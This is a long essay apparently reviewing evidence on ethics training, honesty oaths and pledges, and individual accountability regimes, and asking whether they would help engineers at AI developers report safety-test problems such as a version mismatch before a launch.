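Meta-analyses of ethics courses look more encouraging than the field studies. One combined 66 studies of courses for scientists, covering 10,069 participants, and found sizeable benefits that had grown over time. Another covered business schools and company training, and found that focused workshops for professionals worked especially well. But an older meta-analysis of 25 business ethics programmes found only a minimal effect on perceptions, awareness and behaviour. The Haskayne School of Business at the University of Calgary reviewed six such meta-analyses and judged the programmes minimally to moderately effective. It also found that results can depend on how researchers evaluate a programme.

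Most of these evaluations do not measure conduct. *How Do We Know What Works?*, by Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, examined how researchers had evaluated 380 ethics training programmes in 243 studies. According to PRSB, a police registration board in Victoria, Australia, a review of such evaluations found that they mostly record trainees' reactions, such as whether people enjoyed the course and thought it useful, and seldom their behaviour or decisions. Results for the whole organisation, such as fewer violations, were missing altogether.

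Reviews of workplace training find the same problem. In *Outcomes of Ethics Training Programs in the Workplace* (2026), Mehdiabadi and colleagues review 41 studies and find a positive effect overall, with some mixed results. They criticise researchers for concentrating on how people reason about moral problems and for choosing outcomes that are convenient to measure. An earlier review of 92 studies, *Business Ethics Training in Human Resource Development*, called knowledge about whether such training works "still rather fragile".

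Researchers have reason to choose these outcomes. A test after the course is cheap, everyone present can take it, and the results are available the same day. Measuring conduct requires company records, which a company may not want outsiders to publish. A survey by ECI, an association of ethics and compliance professionals, found that practitioners ranked changing behaviour and preventing misconduct as the most important aims of training, but that few used methods that achieve them (ECI, 2017).

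Training may therefore have a large average effect in these meta-analyses but only a small effect on conduct, because some of the gain in knowledge can be lost at each step between knowing a rule and acting on it. Nobody knows how much is lost, and the amount probably varies with the job.

Some research on training measures results more directly. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) combined 157 studies and examined indicators of safety as well as the factors that precede it. For ethics training, the few field studies deserve more weight than the many course evaluations that measured opinions or test scores.

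### How training might work

Kowaleski and colleagues think the exam changed what advisers regard as acceptable. A young adviser who has studied many cases of unfair commissions may see other ways of taking a client's money as wrong too. This would explain why theft and forgery fell, and why training had more effect on people who had not yet learned the habits of a workplace. Sutherland adds, in comments that MIT Sloan published, that training can make people value their reputation more and make misconduct psychologically harder. An engineer who had learned the same kind of lesson would think nobody should sign an outdated test result.

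Park's results fit a simpler explanation, that training briefly makes people think about rules they already accept. If so, the timing of a course matters more than its depth, and a ten-minute discussion with the launch team on Monday morning might do more than a full day of training in the spring. Traffic cases rose after the Ghanaian award ceremony, which is consistent with this explanation, but the ceremony also publicly recognized officers, which could have motivated them by itself.

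Harris and colleagues based their course on shared identity, the idea that people behave in ways that fit their group. They found that it improved professional values among the roughly 60 per cent of officers who had joined the police to serve the community, but had no effect on the rest. They had not registered this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If it holds, a course can revive a motive that people already had but will struggle to give them a new one. Many people join AI developers partly out of concern about AI, and training might appeal to that concern. People who came mainly for the money or the technical problems might not respond.

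A shared identity should presumably work better when many colleagues share it, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the Ghanaian trial, the effect on a trained officer was largely the same whether few or many colleagues from the same district had attended. Harris and colleagues also cite an experiment with Ukrainian law students, in which integrity training reduced their willingness to facilitate bribes only when they learned that most of their peers had received it too. The results may differ because students deciding about a bribe care what others will do, while a coin toss at home involves no one else.

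The Ghanaian course combined reflection, role-play, team-building, reminders and awards, so the trial cannot show which part worked. An AI developer could cheaply copy the "Agent of Change" lapel pins, for example, but the role-play may have produced the whole effect.

### How training can backfire

People sometimes respond to pressure by doing the opposite, which psychologists call reactance. The usual explanation is that people value their freedom to choose and try to recover it when someone threatens it. In *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages* (2011), Lisa Legault and colleagues tested versions of a brochure against prejudice. Participants whose brochure told them they must not be prejudiced ended up more prejudiced than people who had read no such message, while a version that stressed readers' own reasons for valuing equality reduced prejudice.

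Compulsory training may also backfire in companies. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev, in *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (2016), reported that five years after US companies made diversity training compulsory for managers, the share of Black women in management had fallen by 9 per cent on average. They thought this was because managers resented being forced to attend. The comparison was observational, and diversity is a more politically divisive subject than accurate safety records. Engineers who resent a compulsory safety video are more likely to click through it and take the safety team's next message less seriously than to falsify a test result in protest.

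Another risk is moral licensing, in which someone who has recently done something good may feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. In an experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001), people who were first given a chance to reject openly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. An engineer who has just spent a day on an ethics course might likewise feel that they have already done their part for safety.

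The evidence for moral licensing has weakened. In 2015 Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average effect size of 0.31, but published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for publication bias, their estimates ranged from about zero to 0.18. Most of the experiments involve small choices made within minutes of each other, so they show little about whether an ethics course affects a launch decision months later.

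An employer's good deeds might also make employees feel licensed to behave badly. John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017) by hiring more than 3,000 people for a short online job and telling some of them about the company's charitable giving. About 20 per cent more workers shirked when they had been told. These were temporary workers with no attachment to the employer, so the result may not apply to a research laboratory. But it should worry companies whose staff hear every week that their mission is to make AI safe. An engineer might think that leaving one version number unchecked matters less because the company is careful.

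Training can also mislead people about what is normal. A course full of stories about engineers hiding test results may lead people to think that many engineers do it. In the survey experiment with 1,005 managers, a code illustrated with pictures of appropriate behaviour lowered managers' intentions to misbehave, while a code with pictures of misconduct had no significant effect. The experiment tested codes rather than courses, but trainers can easily include examples of people who raised a problem and got the launch postponed.

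These effects don't seem to be typical of ethics training. In the studies of advisers, the multinational and the police, the average effects on conduct were positive or too small to detect. The risk of backfiring is a good reason to avoid scolding and to measure what happens after a course, but a weak reason to avoid training altogether.

### What would carry over to AI developers

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a trial that measures how ethics training affects conduct, so any forecast relies on comparisons with other occupations. Of the lessons from those occupations, the case for thorough training early in a career probably applies best to AI developers. A new graduate on an evaluation team has few habits to unlearn, and could spend several days working through past launches in which testers missed something. Researchers with ten years' experience would probably change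 less. In-person practice on specific decisions also seems a better use of money than a general video, and developers could schedule it shortly before launches.

The type of wrongdoing is very different, however. Advisers who forge signatures and police who take bribes know roughly that they are breaking a rule, and they gain from it personally. The engineer with the mismatched version number only avoids some work that evening. The rule may not cover the engineer's case, and the old result may still be valid. Training could help the engineer recognise the problem, which matters less in bribery, where everyone understands what is happening. But training designed to strengthen resistance to temptation might do little for someone who is unsure.

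Regulators also keep a public record of advisers' misconduct that future employers and customers can consult. If training worked partly by making advisers value their reputation, as Sutherland suggests, some of its effect depends on that record. AI engineers have no equivalent, so although a colleague may remember who ignored a test result, a future employer will usually never hear about it.

Incentives at AI developers resemble those in the settings where Park found training least effective. Staff work to meet launch dates against strong competitors, and a safety shortcut may be legal. A developer that trains staff to raise concerns but promotes those who ship fastest would repeat the pattern that Harris and colleagues suspected in Ghana. The developer could check for this by comparing the careers of staff who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues who did not.

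Ethics training might also cause careful people to leave. Kowaleski and colleagues found that advisers with more ethics study were more likely to leave scandal-hit employers, and Beasley quotes their warning that a poor culture can create "a vicious cycle" as such people go. When safety staff resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, they drew public attention to the companies' problems but left fewer people inside who might object to the next launch. In finance, departures predicted later scandals, so boards and outside auditors could reasonably treat a run of resignations as a warning. There are still too few frontier AI developers to test whether resignations predict anything in AI.

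A developer could test its own training more easily than finance can, because it can plant errors instead of waiting for rare misconduct. Suppose 40 per cent of untrained engineers report a planted version mismatch, and the developer hopes training will raise this to 50 per cent. If engineers acted independently, a trial would need about 385 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. But teammates influence each other, so each additional engineer from the same team adds less information. With teams of ten and modest similarity within teams (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the trial would need about 560 people in each group, or 112 teams in all. A developer with 60 teams could reliably detect only a rise to about 54 per cent or more. Two developers of that size could run the same trial and pool their results.

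## Oaths, pledges and ceremonies

If ordinary training mostly reminds people of rules they already accept, as Park's results suggest, a company could do the same for less money with an oath. A statement such as "I confirm these figures are correct" above a signature box reminds people of a rule just when they might break it.

Oaths can do more than remind people of their obligations. When someone makes a promise in front of colleagues, the colleagues expect them to keep it and may notice a lapse. A graduation ceremony marks someone as a member of a profession, whose standards may differ from an employer's. That membership can last a career, whereas the effect of a reminder may fade within the hour. Most experiments test reminders, but the best-known professional oaths rely mainly on promises and membership, so the experimental evidence applies poorly to them.

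### A ring and a tribunal

Most engineering graduates in Canada take part in the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer. Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer at the University of Toronto, asked Rudyard Kipling to write the text, and the first ceremony took place in 1925. Graduates make promises in front of working engineers, including one not to pass "Bad Workmanship or Faulty Material". They then receive an iron or steel ring, which they wear on the little finger of their writing hand so that it touches the page as they draw or sign. According to a popular but false story, the first rings came from a bridge at Quebec whose collapse killed 75 workers in 1907.

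The ring is a clever reminder of the promise, at least for engineers who still work on paper. But the organisation that runs the ceremony cannot punish anyone for breaking that promise. Provincial regulators license engineers and can revoke a licence whether or not the engineer wears a ring.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Canada's ring ceremony makes engineers more careful. Nearly all engineering graduates attend, and the few who don't probably differ in other ways. Comparisons with countries that have no ring are also difficult because their building codes, courts and climates differ from Canada's. The United States has had a voluntary version, the Order of the Engineer, since 1970. Researchers could compare its members with the many engineers who never joined, but careful engineers may be more likely to join.

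The Dutch bankers' oath is backed by penalties. The Netherlands introduced the oath for senior people in finance in 2013, after the financial crisis, and extended it to all bank staff, roughly 90,000 people, in 2015. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a commitment to put the interests of clients and society above one's own. Anybody can report a bank employee to a foundation that enforces the industry's rules. The foundation's disciplinary tribunal can reprimand the employee, order training, impose a fine of up to €25,000 or bar the person from banking for up to three years.

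The tribunal's cases involve staff who, for example, forged customers' signatures or looked up the accounts of people they knew. These are clear breaches by individuals. A decision to sell a bad product to thousands of customers usually passes through several committees, so a tribunal that judges one person at a time will probably struggle with it.

Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers studied how Dutch financial staff perceived the oath in *Swearing to be a good banker* (2017), but not how it affected their conduct. It is much harder to establish whether the oath has reduced misconduct. All Dutch banks adopted it together, at a time of stricter supervision, so there is no bank without it for comparison. The number of tribunal rulings depends partly on who is willing to report a colleague. Even a clear fall in misconduct wouldn't show whether bankers were keeping a promise or avoiding the tribunal.

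### Experiments on reminders and pledges

Experiments can test whether a promise affects behaviour when there is no punishment for breaking it. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely offered students money for each number puzzle they said they had solved. The researchers checked only some students' work, so the others could exaggerate. Beforehand, each student had listed either ten books they had read at school or as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember. The unchecked students claimed about one puzzle more than the checked students if they had listed books, but no more if they had listed Commandments. In another experiment, cheating disappeared when students signed a statement that the study fell under MIT's honour system, although MIT had no such system.

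In 2018, Bruno Verschuere, Ewout Meijer and colleagues reported on an attempt by 19 laboratories to repeat the Ten Commandments experiment with about 4,700 participants. Among participants who could cheat, those who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than those who recalled books. In the original experiment, the Commandments group claimed nearly one and a half fewer. The laboratories did not repeat the honour-system experiment, so their result is stronger evidence against religious reminders than against pledges.

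In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Ariely and others reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top beforehand rather than at the bottom afterwards. Some of the evidence came from a car insurer, whose customers appeared to declare about 10 per cent more miles when they signed first, although more miles meant higher premiums. The idea attracted attention partly because moving a signature line costs almost nothing. In 2020 the same researchers, with new colleagues, published six further studies of more than 4,500 people and found no benefit from signing first. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, presented strong evidence that the insurance data were fabricated. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

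By then other researchers had relied on it. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, used an honour pledge as a benchmark for their idea that a company's good works make its staff more honest. They cited the 2012 paper as evidence that pledges work, but their experiment doesn't depend on it. They hired 697 people online, for one to three dollars each, to phone five numbers, leave a voicemail if nobody answered and report the results. Workers earned an extra 25 cents for each survey response they obtained.

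The researchers secretly owned all five phone numbers and never answered, so any survey response was made up. A missing voicemail showed that the worker had not made a call they claimed to have made. About 45 per cent of workers reported completing all five calls without attempting any.

Workers who signed a pledge to report honestly made 0.28 fewer false voicemail reports on average, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The average across the experiment was about 2.5 per worker. Among workers who had not read that the company gave glasses to children in need, the reduction was 0.54. The pledge seemed to affect mainly people who would have lied about one call. The number who lied about all five changed little, and false claims for bonuses did not fall. A pledge may therefore have the most effect on people who are already fairly honest.

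Zickfeld and colleagues ran seven studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico, publishing their plans in advance to prevent selective analysis. Participants played private games for money, similar to the die roll in the Ghanaian police trial, and some first typed a promise to tell the truth. The oath reduced dishonesty by an effect size of 0.13, meaning the average person who took it was more honest than about 55 per cent of those who did not. An earlier meta-analysis had found an effect of 0.24, with signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. Field studies of such pledges had found mixed support or none.

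Some participants had a partner, and in most of the studies the two shared the winnings. Having a partner did not by itself make people significantly more dishonest, but the oath had only about half as much effect among people with partners (0.07). This weakens the case for using pledges in companies, where almost everyone has partners.

Zickfeld then led a larger study of how an oath's wording affects honesty. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, 21,506 people earned money in a sorting task and reported their income, on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. They could lie without consequences. The researchers compared 21 oaths with no oath, and 10 of the oaths made people significantly more honest.

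The most effective oath committed people specifically to honesty about their final income from the sorting task, and cut the share who lied from 31.3 to 18.5 per cent. Oaths stating that misreporting was forbidden also worked well. Oaths about the person's character ("I am an honest person") or the trust of fellow citizens had no significant effect. Oaths worked better immediately before people reported their income than at the start of the experiment. Typing the words out, rather than ticking a box, strengthened some of the more effective oaths.

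The specific wording may work because it leaves less room for excuses. Someone can underreport their income slightly and still agree that they are an honest person. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) suggests that moral and social appeals may have done little because participants reported in private, and that such appeals may suit public declarations better. That would favour ceremonies like the Canadian one, but the study did not test it. Company value statements such as OpenAI's "We build for safety at every step" are closer to the oaths that failed.

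### How a launch decision differs

These experiments use small stakes, one-off choices and clear-cut lies, so they test a different kind of choice from the one facing the engineer who finds a version mismatch on Monday evening. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, for example, measured how many online workers reported flipping ten heads in a row, which happens by chance about once in 1,024 attempts.

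| | In the experiments | On Monday evening |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | The participant knows it | Colleagues can reasonably disagree about whether the old test still holds |
| The cost of honesty | Cents or a few dollars | A two-day delay and perhaps the goodwill of the team |
| Who gains from dishonesty | Usually the participant, sometimes a partner | Everybody who wants the launch to go ahead |
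| What honesty requires | A true answer to a direct question | Raising a problem that nobody asked about |
| How often the choice comes up | Once, or a few times in a session | At every launch, for years |

An oath's effect may depend heavily on how many people gain from the lie. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested a truth-telling oath on future managers who were about to send messages to another player. Dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 per cent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.070). The oath more than halved selfish lies, which cost the other player money, but did much less to reduce lies that benefited both players. An engineer who leaves an outdated test result in a report is doing colleagues a favour and could easily think of it as loyalty, while the people who might be harmed are absent.

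A bigger gap is that safety work requires people to speak up without being asked. Somebody who promises to report honestly can keep the promise by answering truthfully when questioned, without ever raising a problem that nobody asked about. Of the experiments described here, the phone-call study comes closest to safety work, because workers claimed to have done checks that they had skipped. Even there, the workers knew that they had skipped them.

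### Proposals for an AI developers' oath

Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, drafted an oath for AI practitioners in 2018 by adapting the Hippocratic oath. *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to* (Thompson, 2026) called for a Hippocratic oath for technology workers in general.

The most developed proposal would make the oath part of a licensed profession. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that companies have commercial reasons to cut corners, governments lack the speed and expertise to stop them, and lawsuits against technology companies rarely succeed. Sharma therefore proposes rules for the engineers themselves. Anyone building commercial AI products would need standard training and a licence, would have to follow mandatory technical and ethical rules, and could lose their livelihood for careless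 work. Sharma's main example is the medical AI tools that developers rushed out during the pandemic in 2020. Reviewers found basic errors in how the tools were trained and tested, and concluded that none was ready for patients.

Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that belonging to a profession would let engineers object to an order as contrary to professional standards "without having to resign". An association would set the standards, investigate breaches and protect its members. For an engineer given such an order, this protection would probably matter more than the words of the oath. It would also supply some of what Mittelstadt found missing when comparing AI development with medicine.

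Licensing engineers would do little unless companies also needed their consent to release a model. Sharma describes engineers as the people with the actual power to shape AI. That is true of many design choices but less true of launches, which senior managers usually approve. Bridge engineers have a stronger position because the law often requires a licensed engineer to seal the drawings. An AI licence would work similarly if no model could go on sale until a licensed evaluator had signed the safety report. The company could still look for a more agreeable evaluator, but that person would also risk losing their licence.

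Engineers also disagree about what would do harm. Some think faster progress will save lives, as Sharma acknowledges, and they could sincerely take an oath to serve humanity and then vote against the delay. Professional standards would have to settle specific questions, such as how much further training makes an old test invalid. Sharma accepts this will take time, and says professions develop when practitioners can meet freely and share what they know. That may be difficult for staff at competing companies with secrets to protect.

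### Rituals inside AI companies

No frontier AI developer appears to require all its staff to take a personal safety oath. The industry's most public ceremony of 2026 was the signing of the White House accord, which required no promises from individual engineers. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026). Reported rituals inside the companies have mostly concerned belief in a mission.

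The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests. He burned it at a leadership retreat to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. The ceremony gave the people watching no specific duty that anyone could later check, though it may have meant a lot to them.

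Hiring at Anthropic has a ceremonial side. All candidates have a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues have nominated, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Two former employees dispute that the interview includes this question, Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic* reports, and another described such questions as suggestions rather than a script. Co-founder Daniela Amodei has said the company has held culture interviews from the beginning.

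An answer in a job interview is a weak form of promise, because the candidate badly wants the job. Mint reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One anonymous applicant said they had admitted they would not be happy with worthless shares, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If so, the question may select people who care about safety, but it will also select people who have worked out what to say.

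Chief executive Dario Amodei speaks to the whole company twice a month, at meetings that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese account of Washington Post reporting, says that Amodei encourages discussion at these meetings and that more than ten current and former staff described a shared mission to protect humanity. However, a recruiter reportedly told one rejected candidate that the interview tested willingness to join a "cult", and some outsiders said that staff often repeated Amodei's positions.

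Amodei also asks recruits who have turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices decided the matter. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that, by Amodei's own account, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Anthropic's filing for its share sale describes its culture as a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment", while critics such as Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI have listed actions that they say undermine the company's safety commitments.

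A strong sense of mission could make an engineer braver or more reluctant to embarrass the team. Burbano and Chiles found that online workers lied less about their calls when the company gave glasses to poor children, whereas List and Momeni found an increase in shirking. But in a separate survey by Burbano and Chiles about an imaginary job, people who doubted that the charitable employer was doing good said they would be more likely to lie. Talk of a mission may therefore make believers more honest but irritate sceptics, and a frontier AI developer with thousands of staff will have both.

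### A pledge on Monday evening

Suppose the developer asks all staff to sign a pledge every January to "put safety first". The engineer could remember it on Monday evening, decide that three weeks of extra model training probably changed nothing, and sign the safety report with a clear conscience. The pledge would have no effect because the engineer sees the decision as a technical judgement, though somebody else might see it as an ethical choice.

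The experiments suggest a different pledge. Just before signing the report, the engineer has to type, "The tests in this report used the version we are releasing." The engineer knows this is false. The wording turns a vague worry into a choice like the one participants faced in the laboratory, where a specific promise at the right moment had some effect.

The engineer then needs someone to tell. A manager who wants the launch to go ahead could ask a colleague to sign instead, or soften the wording to "a recent version". The Los Angeles Times reports that in October 2026 three researchers who said OpenAI had fired them wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Engineers who believe this about their own employer may type the false sentence and feel worse about it. The pledge would be much more useful if a refusal to sign went automatically to a reviewer outside the launch team.

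Even a good pledge would probably have a modest effect. If 40 per cent of engineers would report the mismatch without a pledge, an effect size of 0.13 would raise this to about 46 per cent. A developer would need roughly 1,000 engineers in each group to detect that change reliably. With fewer, the developer could still count how often people refuse to sign, which it could not learn from a yearly pledge.

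Software can compare version numbers, so a typed statement is more useful for matters that software can't easily check, such as whether the testers had enough time to draw out the model's full abilities.

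## Holding individuals accountable

Typing a statement that the tests covered the release version reminds the engineer of a rule and puts the engineer's name on the record, so anyone who later finds a mistake will know whom to question. Regulators and companies often hope that putting names to decisions will make people more careful. Whether it does depends partly on what they mean by accountability, a word people use for at least four things that can exist separately.

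Felt responsibility is a person's own sense that a matter is theirs to look after. An engineer who checks another team's test without being asked has it. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to an explanation, such as a board committee. Liability means facing consequences, such as a fine, a lost bonus or dismissal. Blame is a judgement that other people make after something has gone wrong.

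Individual accountability combines answerability, the duty to explain one's decisions, with liability, being subject to penalties for them. Either can exist without the other. A witness at a public hearing may have to explain a decision to people who cannot punish anyone, while shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine without having known about the offence. Blame can also fall on somebody who had no duty to explain anything beforehand. People can feel responsible without being accountable, as when an engineer feels responsible for a launch that managers approve without asking anyone. Managers who tell staff that safety is everyone's job are mostly trying to strengthen that feeling.

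Blame comes after a decision and so cannot improve it, but fear of blame can change what people write down and whom they tell. Some organisations therefore adopt a "just culture", which protects people who make honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness.

### Many hands and the nearest human

People tend to feel less responsible when others share a task, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed one other person could hear and 31 per cent of those who believed four others could.

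If five people each had a 31 per cent chance of acting, independently of one another, there would be about an 84 per cent chance that at least one would act (1 − 0.69⁵). For two people at 62 per cent, the figure is 86 per cent, so extra listeners added almost nothing to the victim's chances. A developer that sends a safety report to five reviewers instead of one may also gain little, unless each reviewer has something different to check. But the listeners were strangers in an emergency who could not see each other. In a 2020 study of street fights caught on security cameras, Richard Philpot and colleagues found that a victim was more likely to get help when more people were present.

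Diffusion of responsibility affects how people act, and a related problem arises when judging them afterwards. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in such different ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson rejected both always blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing, and blaming the whole group equally. He wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they could have known and acted otherwise.

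Several people contributed to the version mismatch. The testers used the copy they had, the training team kept improving the model as planned, and the release manager set a date that looked reasonable at the time. Each could give a fair account of their own part, and none of them decided to ship an untested model.

Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

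One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control room operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and within two weeks a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had put up with a recurring blockage instead of shutting the reactor down.

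Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. Investigators also found that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

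Elish accepts that the operators made real mistakes, and that some accidents don't follow the pattern of blaming the operator. After a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 overdosed patients in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the software, perhaps because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. A few chosen cases cannot show how common moral crumple zones are, but they do show that a company satisfied with blaming the operator has little reason to fix the control room.

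### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychology experiments in which some participants expected to justify their decisions and others did not. They wanted to find out when accountability reduces errors of judgement and when it has no effect or makes them worse. They concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy. People should not know the audience's own opinion, and it should ask more about how they reached the decision than about how things turned out.

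The timing of accountability matters because people who have already made up their minds tend to defend themselves. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock gave participants the evidence in a criminal case in different orders. Participants usually gave too much weight to what they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this error, but those who found out after reading the evidence did not. In a later study by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had already committed to an opinion responded to accountability by thinking up more arguments for it.

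People are tempted to agree with an audience whose opinion they know. *Do the Right Thing* tested this with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards information acceptable to the people they answered to. An engineer explaining a problem to a manager who has already planned the launch is in much the same position.

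Holding people accountable for their process also has limits. Across three studies of judgement, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that people who had to justify their method did better than people who answered for results, but only in relatively simple tasks, not in complex ones where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Checking that two version numbers match is simple, but deciding whether three more weeks of training could have given the model a new ability is complex, because it depends on what the training contained and how hard the original testers tried. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also caution that the experiments pay too little attention to the relationship between the people who answer and the people they answer to.

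### How answering for results can entrench a bad decision

In a 1976 study by Barry Staw, business students chose which of a company's divisions should receive research money, then learned how their choice had turned out. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while the other groups gave the division funded earlier roughly $9 million or less. Those who felt responsible for a failure apparently spent more in the hope of proving themselves right. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people put less money into a failing choice when they expected to be judged on their method rather than their results.

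The same thing could happen to an executive who approved early testing for the new model and told the board that the result was reassuring. On Monday evening the executive learns of the mismatch. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the extra training has added a dangerous ability and, if it has, a 20 per cent chance that it causes harm for which the executive is punished. The executive then has a 1 per cent chance of being punished after a launch, but is certain to be criticised for a two-day delay. An executive who cared only about personal consequences would launch unless the punishment for harm were more than 100 times as bad as the criticism for delay. The harm to the public might be thousands of times worse than a delay, but the executive can lose only a job, some money and a reputation.

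If the launch goes well, the shortcut looks like good judgement, and the executive will probably take it again. After 20 such launches, there is an 82 per cent chance that the executive has faced no trouble (0.99²⁰) and a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the models had a dangerous ability (1 − 0.95²⁰). A repeat test is now more threatening than at the first launch, because a bad result would cast doubt on every earlier decision.

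These probabilities are invented, and a conscientious executive would also weigh the harm to other people. But the example shows how a good record can make a bad method harder to abandon. A reviewer who asked which version the team tested would have objected at the first launch, regardless of the outcome. However, staff who answer only for their method can follow every step on paper without caring whether the model is safe, so results still matter as a check on the method.

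### Britain's senior managers regime

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is probably the most thorough attempt to make named individuals responsible for decisions across a whole industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. In its words, "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime began in 2016 for banks, and regulators later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

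Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and a duty to take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business. Regulators approve senior managers before they start. Firms must certify each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules cover nearly everyone else. Hickman (2023) argues in *Reforming Bank Culture* that fines on firms had become a cost of doing business and that behaviour changes only when individuals face personal risk.

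The "reasonable steps" test is close to the kind of accountability the experiments support. Senior managers know about the duty when they take the job, and regulators judge them on what they did to prevent a problem. However, regulators usually look closely only after something has gone wrong, so a manager who fails to take reasonable steps and gets lucky may never have to explain that failure.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, was the first to evaluate the regime in depth. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported that 94 per cent of the senior managers and 96 per cent of the firms that answered its survey thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA advised caution about these results because it was surveying firms it regulates. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* added that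 the sample covered less than a tenth of about 1,500 institutions.

People with less to gain gave more modest responses. In an independent survey of bank employees, 58 per cent agreed in 2016 that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and 66 per cent did in 2019. Staff opinion of their leaders improved, but the industry was also changing its pay rules and structure in those years, and there was no comparison group.

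The PRA's records of discipline and pay are more direct evidence of conduct. Firms must notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 senior roles. The number may be low because managers behaved very well or because firms avoided formal discipline. Firms also cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to these cuts, because separate pay rules already allowed them.

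The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, interviewed 45 people, most of them at 15 banks and building societies. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* describes senior managers who could explain their duties clearly, and tighter controls on approving new products. But many firms could not explain what would count as a breach of the conduct rules in their business, and most could not show that their assessments of certified staff worked. The FCA did not check the interviews against documents.

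*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) also relies on interviews with industry insiders. Some described more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. Both groups could be right, since a manager who expects to explain a decision in five years will write more down whether or not the decision is any better. Across all these evaluations, the clearest change is in documentation, and the evidence that conduct improved comes mostly from the people whose conduct was being evaluated.

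Penalties have been rare. Hickman had counted one by early 2023, a fine on Jes Staley, then head of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. She thought the low number might reflect weak enforcement, though she allowed that it might instead mean the regime was preventing misconduct. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* describes a later case as only the third successful action against a senior manager under the conduct rules.

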